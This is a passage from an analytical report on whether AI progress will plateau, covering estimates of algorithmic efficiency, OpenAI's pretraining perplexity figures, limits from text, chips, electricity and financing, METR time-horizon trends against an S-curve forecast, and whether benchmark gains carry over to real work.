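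The sixfold figure is also very sensitive to k, the gain from extra compute. Ho and colleagues divide the yearly gain at fixed compute by k and use the result as an exponent: exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6. With k from Meta's Llama 2 models, the estimate is fourfold a year, and with k from Llama 3.1 it is twentyfold. The full range, from 1 to 50, includes 2.5, so the two estimates don't contradict each other.

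Estimates that include all of post-training tend to be higher. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guesses a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a factor of 16 to 60 a year. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. This measures how little compute a follower needs to catch up, and followers have an advantage because they can train on text that a stronger model has written.

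*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives an estimate at the low end. Patel and Han took a public recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text, from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Over that period, better text was worth 12 times the compute and better recipes 3.7 times. Together they were worth about 15 times the compute, or a factor of 1.57 a year.

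| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small pretraining runs with public methods and data, 2019–2025 | 1.6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training time to match GPT-2's error, 2019–2026 | 2.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark capability of frontier models | 6 times (1 to 50) |
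| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

Patel and Han suspect that their method undervalues better model designs, which mainly let developers train very large models without the run breaking down. Better data may also matter less to a large model, which has room to learn from mediocre text as well as good. Most of their data gains came from filtering the same web crawl more cleverly, and a developer can't keep doing that indefinitely.

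### Whether better methods depend on bigger runs

Gundlach and colleagues question whether a developer could keep gaining efficiency if its compute stopped growing. They began with an earlier estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain the gains, they removed well-known improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from a new basic design, gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9.

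They found much larger gains when they compared basic designs at different scales. Current language models mostly use the Transformer, a design from 2017 that lets a model draw directly on any earlier part of the text. Its predecessor, the LSTM, reads the text in order and carries forward a running summary. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they estimated that switching to the Transformer improved efficiency 352-fold, the 2022 correction to the scaling law 3.7-fold, and everything else in their tally 2.6-fold. Together these multiply to about 3,400-fold, and the two largest changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

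On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas came from two ideas whose benefits grew as training runs got larger. A freeze in compute would then slow algorithmic progress even if researchers could still run all their experiments. Small developers would also gain less than large ones. At the smallest scales, the whole period's improvements might amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better chips.

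Anson Ho finds the idea plausible but the evidence weak. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, but the conclusions extend up to 10^23. Capabilities also improved in the year before his February 2026 assessment without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also can't account for the sixfold estimate, because nearly all the models behind that estimate are Transformers.

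Cunningham and colleagues accept that past improvements favoured large runs, but suggest this may be because developers expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods that would make good use of it. If compute stopped growing, developers would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale. Nobody has tested this, because compute has not stopped growing.

### Pretraining since GPT-4

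In November 2026 OpenAI published the prediction errors of its base models (its models as they stand after pretraining), which outsiders had long lacked. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports them as log-perplexity, the average error per token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that error. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

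OpenAI measures whether larger training runs still improve its models by calculating log-perplexity on a fixed sample of company code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of 2.7) to 0.91 for GPT-4 (2.5). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics after an upgrade to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 (2.1).

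Small differences between these numbers compound over a long passage. When the error falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token rises from 37% to 47%. The probability of getting all of a 100-token passage right rises by a factor of about ten billion. Reducing the error by a few per cent can therefore matter a good deal, though Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level.

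The error fell unevenly. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The error has fallen quickly again since GPT-5.3. If the figures are right, people who said pretraining had stalled were largely correct about OpenAI, but its products improved a great deal in the meantime.

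Part of that flat stretch reflects what OpenAI chose to train. GPT-5.5 was its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. Part may also be an artefact, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change would hide some improvement if the results weren't corrected for it. Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that the sample is small. Mowshowitz thinks the shape is probably real.

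OpenAI credits the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and partly to automation. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large training run might explain the jump in capability with Anthropic's Mythos, since the model cost about five times as much to use and was perhaps five times as large.

Anthropic itself gives more credit to better methods than to larger training runs. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who was first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than about five times Epoch AI's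 estimate for GPT-4, which is more than three years older. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, which is a reason to be careful with guesses based on prices.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Compute can matter this much even if training runs are modest, because most of it goes to other work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments and other training that never reached a public product used the rest. A company with more compute can try more ideas, and it may gain more that way than by making its next model bigger.

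## Whether compute, data, power and money can keep growing

Progress could also slow because developers run short of text, chips, electricity or money, even if each unit of these still yields as much progress as before. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. After another ten years at that rate, the largest run would use about ten million times as much compute as today's, so growth has to slow eventually. The plateau forecast depends on how soon that happens and how much it slows progress.

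### Text

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026. They revised this forecast in 2024, when they estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

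The dates depend on how quickly training sets grow. Under the corrected scaling law, training text should grow with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, text should grow about 2.2-fold. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. A developer that started there and followed the law would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2027.

A shortage of text has not stopped pretraining from improving. The date in the first forecast has passed, and OpenAI's prediction errors fell quickly in 2026. Developers can also reuse text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model learned nearly as much from reading the same text about four times as from reading an equal amount of new text. Later passes helped less and less, and after about 40 they were worthless. The estimate of 300 trillion already allows for repetition, so it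 should not be multiplied by four.

Models can also write text for other models to learn from. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that models got worse when each generation learned only from the output of the one before, because rare facts and phrasings dropped out. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the decline stopped if developers kept the original human text and added the generated text to it. Developers can also remove bad output before training, if they can identify it.

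That is easiest for tasks with checkable answers, which offer the best way around a shortage of text. If a model attempts a short programming problem a hundred times and writes 10,000 tokens each time, it produces a million tokens of practice from a few lines of text, and a program can pick out the attempts that worked. The model must already be good enough to succeed occasionally, or there are no successes to reinforce. Since most such tasks are in mathematics and coding, a shortage of human text would probably make progress more uneven before stopping it.

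### Chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing capacity of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, three times as much as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

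The leading AI companies' computing power has grown faster than the industry's total. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. It could quadruple its compute every year by taking a larger share of the world's chips, most of which others were using. That can't continue for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. By about 2030 they could grow only as fast as the chip industry does.

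Some shortages have already arrived. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages in April 2026 because the company lacked servers. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027. In November the IEA added that shortages of memory, power equipment and advanced chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit) would continue in the coming years.

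Even so, a slowdown in chip production would not stop compute from growing. Buyers added the equivalent of roughly 13 million H100s in 2025. If they added the same number every year after that and retired none, the world's stock would still grow by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third. With flat spending, it would grow somewhat faster, since each generation of chips offers more computing per dollar. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, even if the companies run out of room to grow by then.

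Designers are also making chips better suited to running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the latest year measured, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure also takes into account memory and the links between chips.

### Electricity

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Use by AI data centres rose 50%. In April 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, and that use by AI data centres would triple between 2025 and 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reported that the IEA raised its projection for all data centres to 1,000 terawatt-hours in its November outlook.

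If electricity use triples in five years, as the IEA projects, it will grow by about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. Chips are also becoming more efficient. OpenAI's data centres tripled their power capacity in 2025 and roughly quadrupled their computing power, a gain of about a third per watt. At that rate, the IEA's projection would allow the world's AI compute to multiply by about 1.7 each year. The true figure could be higher, because the world's AI compute tripled in 2025 with only 50% more electricity, a larger efficiency gain than OpenAI's.

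OpenAI's own growth would hit a limit sooner. It had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and tripling that every year would bring it to 154 gigawatts by the end of 2029. The IEA expects the world to add only about 120 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds by the end of the decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. OpenAI already plans to grow more slowly. Its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts, and reaching 12 gigawatts, for example, would mean growing 2.5 times a year.

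Waiting times explain much of the IEA's caution. Buyers wait two to three years for a transformer and five for a gas turbine, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply, and the IEA doesn't expect companies to build all of them. Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. But they still have to wait for turbines, and to keep the supply reliable they have to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than they would otherwise need.

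Companies have nevertheless built data centres very quickly so far. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite, and their capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in the two years to September 2026. The power of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The IEA thinks bottlenecks have made the fastest scenarios for the next few years less likely, but that demand could exceed its projections after 2030, once turbine and transformer manufacturers have expanded. Electricity supply therefore seems more likely to slow growth in the late 2020s than to limit it permanently.

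### Money

Hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest data centres, were expected at the start of 2026 to invest about $485 billion in AI that year. By July, analysts expected about $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). Epoch AI's broader count puts worldwide AI investment at nearly $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world economic output. The hyperscalers' investment has been growing by 70% a year, and four more years at that rate would multiply it by about eight.

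The cash that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle generate from their operations is growing by about 23% a year, much more slowly than their investment. By the second quarter of 2026, their investment had begun to exceed that cash, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). If both trends continued, the companies would have to raise 28% of their investment from outside sources a year later, and 48% a year after that.

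Hyperscalers have started to borrow on that scale. On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England warned that they were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in the year, according to Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one area was now more likely to spread to others. Share prices still depended heavily on technology companies earning the profits that investors expect from AI. In July the Bank had said that those bets would pay off only if AI was widely and profitably used, construction succeeded and finance remained easy to get, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

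If the hyperscalers invest $730 billion every year, they will eventually need roughly $910 billion a year in revenue from that investment, on top of the cost of electricity and staff. This assumes that the equipment lasts five years and that lenders and shareholders want a return of 8%. Each year's purchases must then earn about $183 billion a year for five years, and after five years there will be five sets of purchases in use at once. The total is probably too high, since buildings last longer than chips. It also doesn't all have to come from AI companies, because much of the equipment serves advertising and ordinary cloud customers.

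The $910 billion is still a very large sum next to what AI companies earn. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February. Together that is about a thirteenth of $910 billion, and the owners of the data centres receive only part of it. At the fivefold yearly growth that the IEA found among major model providers, revenue would catch up in about a year and a half. At 50% a year it would take more than six years, and investors would probably not wait that long. Both estimates assume that investment stays flat, and if it keeps growing, revenue would take longer to catch up.

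Lenders have so far been willing to fund AI companies ahead of their revenue. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in data centres. Outside investors have since agreed to lend nearly that much for the project, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for Google's AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover some of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion is unprotected and repaid last, so it pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth.

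The example is good evidence that a fast-growing company can borrow several times its revenue. But a supplier's guarantee for its own customer is a clear case of the circular financing that worries the Bank. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would both lose a major customer and potentially owe lenders up to $29 billion. The lenders agreed to these terms before the recent falls in AI companies' share prices. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* reports that some private credit funds had become choosier about AI projects by November.

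Money is probably the input most likely to cause a sudden slowdown. Factories and power lines take years to build and then remain in place, whereas lenders can change their minds within months. Epoch AI sees no guarantee that investment will keep growing quickly after 2026. Once the leading AI companies have no more chips to take over from others, quadrupling their compute every year would require investment to more than double annually. With investment at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, growth at that rate would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

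### How far a compute slowdown would delay progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves as follows:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate is steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute.

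Slower growth in compute therefore holds back both training runs and the search for better methods. If training and experiments keep their shares of total compute, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Growth rates here are measured on a log scale, so half of fourfold growth a year is twofold growth.

A hypothetical series of models illustrates how slower compute growth could delay the date when models reach a given time horizon. In January 2027, the models' 50% time horizon is 20 hours and their 80% horizon is 5 hours. Both horizons double every four months while compute grows fourfold a year, but every eight months if compute growth drops to twofold a year.

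| Milestone | No slowdown | Slowdown from January 2027 | Slowdown from January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (a month's work) at 50% | January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2028 |
| 160 hours at 80% | September 2028 | May 2030 | May 2029 |
| 1,280 hours (eight months' work) at 50% | January 2029 | January 2031 | January 2030 |

The slowdown doesn't delay milestones that models would reach before it starts, and it delays the most distant ones most. Whitfill and colleagues found the same pattern when they used OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. Under that projection, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. Progress slows but continues throughout.

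These delays depend on the assumption that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress. Including human researchers in the calculation changes the delays little. Using estimates of researchers' contribution at OpenAI, and assuming hiring continues as before, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. In the example, the one-month horizon would then arrive in about November 2028 instead of January 2029.

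The result changes much more if algorithms keep improving at the same pace regardless of how much compute researchers have. By Ho and colleagues' figures, compute growth accounts for about 43% of yearly progress, so halving that growth would cut overall progress by only 22%, and the one-month horizon would arrive in April 2028, three months late instead of twelve. The actual delay is probably between three and twelve months, since researchers do need experiments but can choose ones that use less compute. AI systems might also do enough of the research to speed up progress without more chips. The model assumes they won't, but researchers at METR say they can't rule this out.

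Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but share the same methods. Ten times the training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was close to a straight line on a log scale, with some flattening among the largest models. They don't regard results from two families as decisive. If the flattening is real, the delays would be longer, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

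Capabilities have advanced faster since 2024, but the growth of new computing capacity has not sped up, which is some evidence against a strict link between compute and progress. Part of the difference may be a one-off gain from moving compute into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Some companies may also have increased their compute faster than the industry average. Anthropic's spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $6 billion in the second.

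## Exponential or S-shaped curve: what the record shows

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has a long enough record to test whether progress is levelling off. METR describes its growth as exponential, meaning it doubles at regular intervals. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the same data fit an S-shaped curve that had already begun to flatten. Results from the rest of 2026 can be used to check both descriptions.

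### The record since 2019

GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), and Lee gives 30 seconds for GPT-3.5. METR has published two estimates for many later models because it enlarged and corrected its collection of tasks in early 2026. A dash in the table means the model has no estimate for that version of the tasks.

| Model | Released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
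|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 minutes | – |
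| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 719 minutes |

The figure for Opus 4.6 includes a later correction, which also lowered Opus 4.5 to 293 minutes.

On the original tasks, the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, which METR rounds to seven months. Since 2024 it has doubled faster, every 109 days on the original tasks and every 89 on the revised ones. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, and estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks.

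These numbers are roughly consistent. The best model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. Doubling every 3.6 months would have brought the horizon to 47 hours, and doubling every seven months would have brought it to only 7 hours. A trend fitted to many models seldom runs exactly through the first and the last, so a gap of less than one doubling between 27 and 47 hours isn't surprising.

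Another pair of models suggests a much slower pace. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and growth from 12 hours to 27 in nine months means a doubling every 7.7 months. But the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, and growth from 5 hours to 27 would mean a doubling every 3.7 months. The 12-hour and 27-hour figures also come from different tasks.

Changing the tasks can alter the measured pace of growth even when the models stay the same. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon grew 16-fold on the original tasks, doubling every 5.2 months, and 59-fold on the revised tasks, doubling every 3.6 months. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. METR (2026) conceded that it has not defined very precisely what its tasks are a sample of, so reasonable ways of adding tasks could produce quite different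 trends. The November update added more tasks, which were much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Errors in the human times affect the trend less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for failed human attempts, tasks that few people had tried and tasks where METR had only estimated a time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves much more, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger programmers. If it had, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and true growth would be faster than the measured trend.

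### An S-shaped curve through the same models

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's original estimates for 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had considered an S-shaped curve for its own paper. It reported that the inflection, the point where such a curve stops getting steeper and starts to flatten, would lie far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted this logistic curve to the 15 horizons:

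h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon, d is the model's release date, and σ is again the logistic function. The ceiling is γ, while δ₁ and δ₂ determine how steep the curve is and when it bends. The best-fitting curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Its root mean squared error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for a plateau. In their account, base models improved exponentially while developers could afford to keep enlarging them, then levelled off. Training models to reason kept overall progress going, but new technologies tend to improve fastest when they are new, so reasoning would level off too. They expressed this as a product:

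h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base capability and reasoning capability each follow an S-curve over time, and reasoning counts as zero for models without reasoning training. The two are multiplied, on the assumption that reasoning adds more to a better base model. The fitted curves reach their inflection points, where growth starts to slow, on 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Replacing the two S-curves with exponentials raised the typical error from 14 minutes to 54 minutes.

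They also proved a theorem about how a series of temporary advances can look like an exponential. Suppose three technologies each follow an S-curve, their effects multiply, and they flatten one after another at regular intervals. While all three are in early growth, the total grows exponentially. As the first and then the second flatten, the remaining technologies keep the total growing. Growth ends only when the last one flattens, and the total can at most quadruple after that last curve's inflection point.

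Growth still slows as each technology flattens. If the total doubles every four months while all three technologies are growing, it doubles every six months once one has flattened and every twelve once two have. But METR's doubling times became shorter between 2019 and 2025. The two-part model can fit this because its reasoning term has almost no effect until reasoning takes off. In general, though, a product of S-curves speeds up only when new technologies arrive faster than old ones flatten.

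### Why the scale changes the answer

METR fitted its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted their single S-curve to the horizon in minutes. Both fits minimize squared errors, but fitting in minutes gives far more weight to models with long horizons. Suppose a curve is 50% too high for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The two errors count equally on a log scale, but in minutes they are 2.7 and 87, so after squaring, the newer model counts about a thousand times as much.

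A curve fitted to time horizons in minutes depends mostly on the last few models. Their horizons were 56 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 94, 109 (xAI's Grok 4), 138 and 173 (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max). They rose in nearly a straight line, like the middle of an S-curve. A curve fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gives as much weight to the doublings between GPT-2 and GPT-4, when horizons were still seconds or minutes long.

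METR's intervals run from roughly half the estimate to roughly double, both for GPT-4 (2.5 to 10.3 minutes) and for GPT-5 (68 to 281 minutes), so the uncertainty in minutes is much larger for models with longer horizons. Fitting in minutes therefore gives the most weight to the least certain figures, whereas fitting on a log scale treats a factor of two as the same error everywhere. Because the newest horizons are uncertain by an hour or more, cutting the typical error from 18 minutes to 5 is weak evidence for a curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing curves fitted in different ways isn't fair, that they checked the curves only against the data used to fit them, and that the two-part model has more adjustable numbers than METR's.

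Early data also seldom reveal a ceiling, whatever scale they are plotted on. A logistic curve equals an exponential multiplied by the fraction of its ceiling not yet reached. At 1% of its ceiling the curve is only 1% below the exponential, at 10% it is 10% below, and at the inflection point it is 50% below. For a model with a one-hour horizon, curves with ceilings of 100 hours and 1,000 hours differ by less than 1%, far too little to detect when estimates can be wrong by a factor of two.

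METR does not fit a logistic curve, partly because small changes in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. The same problem limits what its exponential fit can establish, because an exponential could match every model so far even if growth is on the lower part of an S-curve with a ceiling well above today's horizons.

### The forecasts against later results

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection, so METR's figures allow a good estimate of the ceiling that the single S-curve implied. The horizon was 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 that July. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes at the inflection on 6 June, which puts the ceiling at about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

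Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks. METR published the estimate on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but the paper's 15 models don't include Opus 4.5. Including it would not have settled the matter, because its confidence interval started at 110 minutes. The estimates from 2026 are much harder to reconcile with the ceiling. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and even the low end of its interval was 5 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 4 hours at 80% success, according to Naam, so its 50% horizon must be longer. The 27-hour horizon from November is eight times the ceiling.

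All the 2026 figures come from newer tasks, which may give recent models longer horizons. The revision raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives 5.3 hours, still only a fifth of 27 hours. The doubling time doesn't fit the curve either. On a logistic curve, the doubling time at the inflection is twice what it was at the start, and it keeps lengthening. If the inflection had come in June 2025, growth would have nearly stopped by November 2026, but METR measured a doubling every 3.6 months at that point.

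The two-part model is harder to test because it stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and only then fell below it. A horizon that starts at one hour in March 2025 and doubles every seven months reaches 3 hours in February 2026, 5 in July and 7 in November. The two-part model should roughly match the first two values and fall below the third. METR estimated 12 hours in February and 27 in November, so both curves were already too low in February, and the plateau expected after July made the two-part model's error larger.

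The two-part model also put a ceiling on the horizon. An S-curve can at most double after its inflection point, and both parts had reached theirs by June 2026, so the horizon could at most quadruple after that. METR's exponential gives 4.4 hours for that month, which makes the limit about 18 hours. The true limit was probably much lower, because base capability had supposedly been flattening for a year and a half.

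METR's original trend, by contrast, was too slow. Growth remained exponential, but at nearly twice the pace of the seven-month doubling. Forecasters who accounted for the faster recent pace came closer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, described guessing in early 2026 that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. That guess looked too low when Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks, but by November the best estimate was only 3 hours above it.

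*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute. The November trend doesn't point to such a slowdown in 2026. But one commenter noticed that the 80% horizon had stagnated after GPT-4, jumped when developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after o3. Another inferred from this that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% horizons. If they were right, reliable performance was improving more slowly than the headline figures suggest, though still exponentially.

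The fast pace may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures that focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that models take without external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier results to compare against.

### Whether growth needs new breakthroughs

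The dates in the paper were wrong, but the theory behind them could still be right. METR's exponential describes past growth without explaining it, so it doesn't guarantee another doubling. If each method of improving models eventually stops producing gains, continued growth depends on finding new methods in time. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible, and said that only knowledge of the field could settle whether another advance as large as reasoning was coming.

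Events in 2026 support part of this account. At OpenAI, reasoning had made up for a long lull in pretraining, but the company's base models then started improving quickly again. This counts against the two-part model, in which base capability was nearly exhausted and could not recover. An S-curve never climbs again after levelling off, but base capability can, because it depends on many separate methods of preparing data, designing models and training them. An observer in mid-2025 could easily have mistaken the pause in OpenAI's base models for a permanent limit.

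AI's contribution to research may be another source of growth. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Whether this is a new breakthrough or a faster way of finding ordinary improvements depends partly on definition. If it is a breakthrough, the two-part model left out a third factor, which was starting to matter just as the model's reasoning curve was due to flatten.

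From GPT-2 to November 2026 the horizon doubled more than 15 times, while developers moved from just enlarging models to training them to reason. This is fair evidence that they have tended to find new methods before the old ones stopped producing gains, but two or three changes of method are too few to give much confidence about the next one. Going from 27 hours to 160 hours, or a month's work, requires about 2.6 doublings, which would take about nine months at the current pace or a year and a half at the pace of 2019 to 2025. METR warns that most month-long jobs require collaboration, which its self-contained tasks leave out, so a 160-hour horizon would not mean that a model could do those jobs.

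## Whether test gains carry over to real work

A time horizon of 27 hours is of little use to an employer if models reach it only on tasks that suit a test. Lee points out that most AI tests use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. At work, one task often depends on another, people change their minds halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. Models could therefore keep improving on tests while their usefulness at work levelled off.

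METR concedes much of this in a list, quoted by Witkin, of how its tasks differ from real ones. A computer scores every task, none involves dealing with other agents, few require care with a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Language models have also scored well before without being useful. According to Second Thoughts, by 2018 they were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were useless for most tasks.

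Developers can make the problem worse by tuning a model to do well on popular tests, a practice known in the industry as benchmaxxing. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came out in autumn 2026 with some of the best test scores of any model. Some Google employees doubted that it was as good in practice, especially at programming, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*. Google stood by the model, as Schoon reported in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (2026).

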